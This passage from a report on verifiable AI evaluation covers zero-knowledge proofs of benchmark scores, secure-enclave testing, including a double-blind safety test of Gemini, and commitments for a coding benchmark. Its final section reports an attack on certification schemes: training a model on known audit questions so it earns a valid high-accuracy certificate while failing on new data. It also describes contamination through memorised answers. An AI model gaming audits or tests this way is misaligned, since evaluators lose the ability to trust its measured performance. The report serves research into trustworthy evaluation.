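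Computing time was the main obstacle. The largest language model they tried was tiny, with 250,000 parameters, and proving each token it wrote took 2,781 seconds. Proving a port in which such a model wrote 500,000 tokens would take about 44 years if the proofs ran one after another. Newer systems aim at larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists two, zkLLM and zkGPT, and *NanoZK* (2026) breaks the job into a separate proof for each layer of the model. For an agent test, the proof would also have to cover the commands the agent ran and the hidden tests. South and colleagues found that even on simple coding problems, proving a result is much harder if the code must stay private.

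In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid secret tasks. They publish the problems, keep the answers private, and have developers submit zero-knowledge proofs that their models' answers are correct. This works for their logic puzzles and number problems because a short calculation can check an answer, but checking a port means running a whole program against hundreds of tests.

PortBench allows an easier partial check. CAISI could publish a hash of the tasks and the record of every attempt, then release both together later. Outsiders could then read how DeepSeek V4 Pro failed a particular port and run the downloadable model on the same task themselves. If the model regularly solved tasks that CAISI had recorded as failures, they would know something was wrong with the tasks, the records or the original run.

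### Secure enclaves and the double-blind test of Gemini

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave. The enclave can receive the sealed suite, check it against the published commitment and run the test without a zero-knowledge proof.

An enclave is also much faster than a purely cryptographic method. When Rajore and colleagues timed both with the model Llama 2 7B, the enclave was about 1% slower than an ordinary server, while the cryptographic method took about 230 times as long. They timed single-answer tests, with no agents.

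Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an enclave that publishes one signed statement linking a test result to the hashes of the model, the test data and the test code. They tried it on standard question, summarisation and toxicity benchmarks with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The enclave had no graphics processor and generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics server. At those speeds, generating 500,000 tokens would take about three days instead of 41 minutes. They expect newer chips to remove most of that delay.

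In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with a commercial model. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud. One set of prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. The other set came from Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier pilot with the British institute and Anthropic had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

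The test showed that two organisations would trust an enclave with a secret model and a secret benchmark. Trask and colleagues report no scores. The protection still depended partly on trusting Google, because the evaluators could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running.

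The prompts asked for harmful content and did not involve agent tasks. An agent suite would also need its task environments and hidden tests inside the enclave, or an encrypted connection to them. The pilot used a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models will need many connected ones. Still, an enclave could have hidden the PortBench tasks from the cloud services through which CAISI tested the American models, which commitments cannot do.

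### Valid proofs, misleading certificates

Even a flawless proof of a score can mislead if the developer knew the test in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* by attacking schemes that certify a hidden model's accuracy or fairness. They designed training data around the known audit questions, without attacking the cryptography. One model earned a valid certificate for over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the schemes were meant to use public datasets. None of the experiments involved agents.

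A cryptographic proof that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified would not rule out contamination, because the model could have memorised the repairs. Luck and colleagues propose testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so the developer has to freeze the model before learning anything about the test. DeepSeek did this, in effect, when it released V4 Pro's weights, since anyone can hash the files and check that a later test uses the same model. With a closed model such as GPT-5.5, outsiders have to trust OpenAI not to change the model it serves.

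Luck and colleagues also doubt that an audit can stay secure if it reuses test data after the model's owner has learned much of it. That doubt applies to opened tasks. It may also apply to an entire suite that an evaluator has sent through a developer's online service, even if every file still matches the suite's published root.
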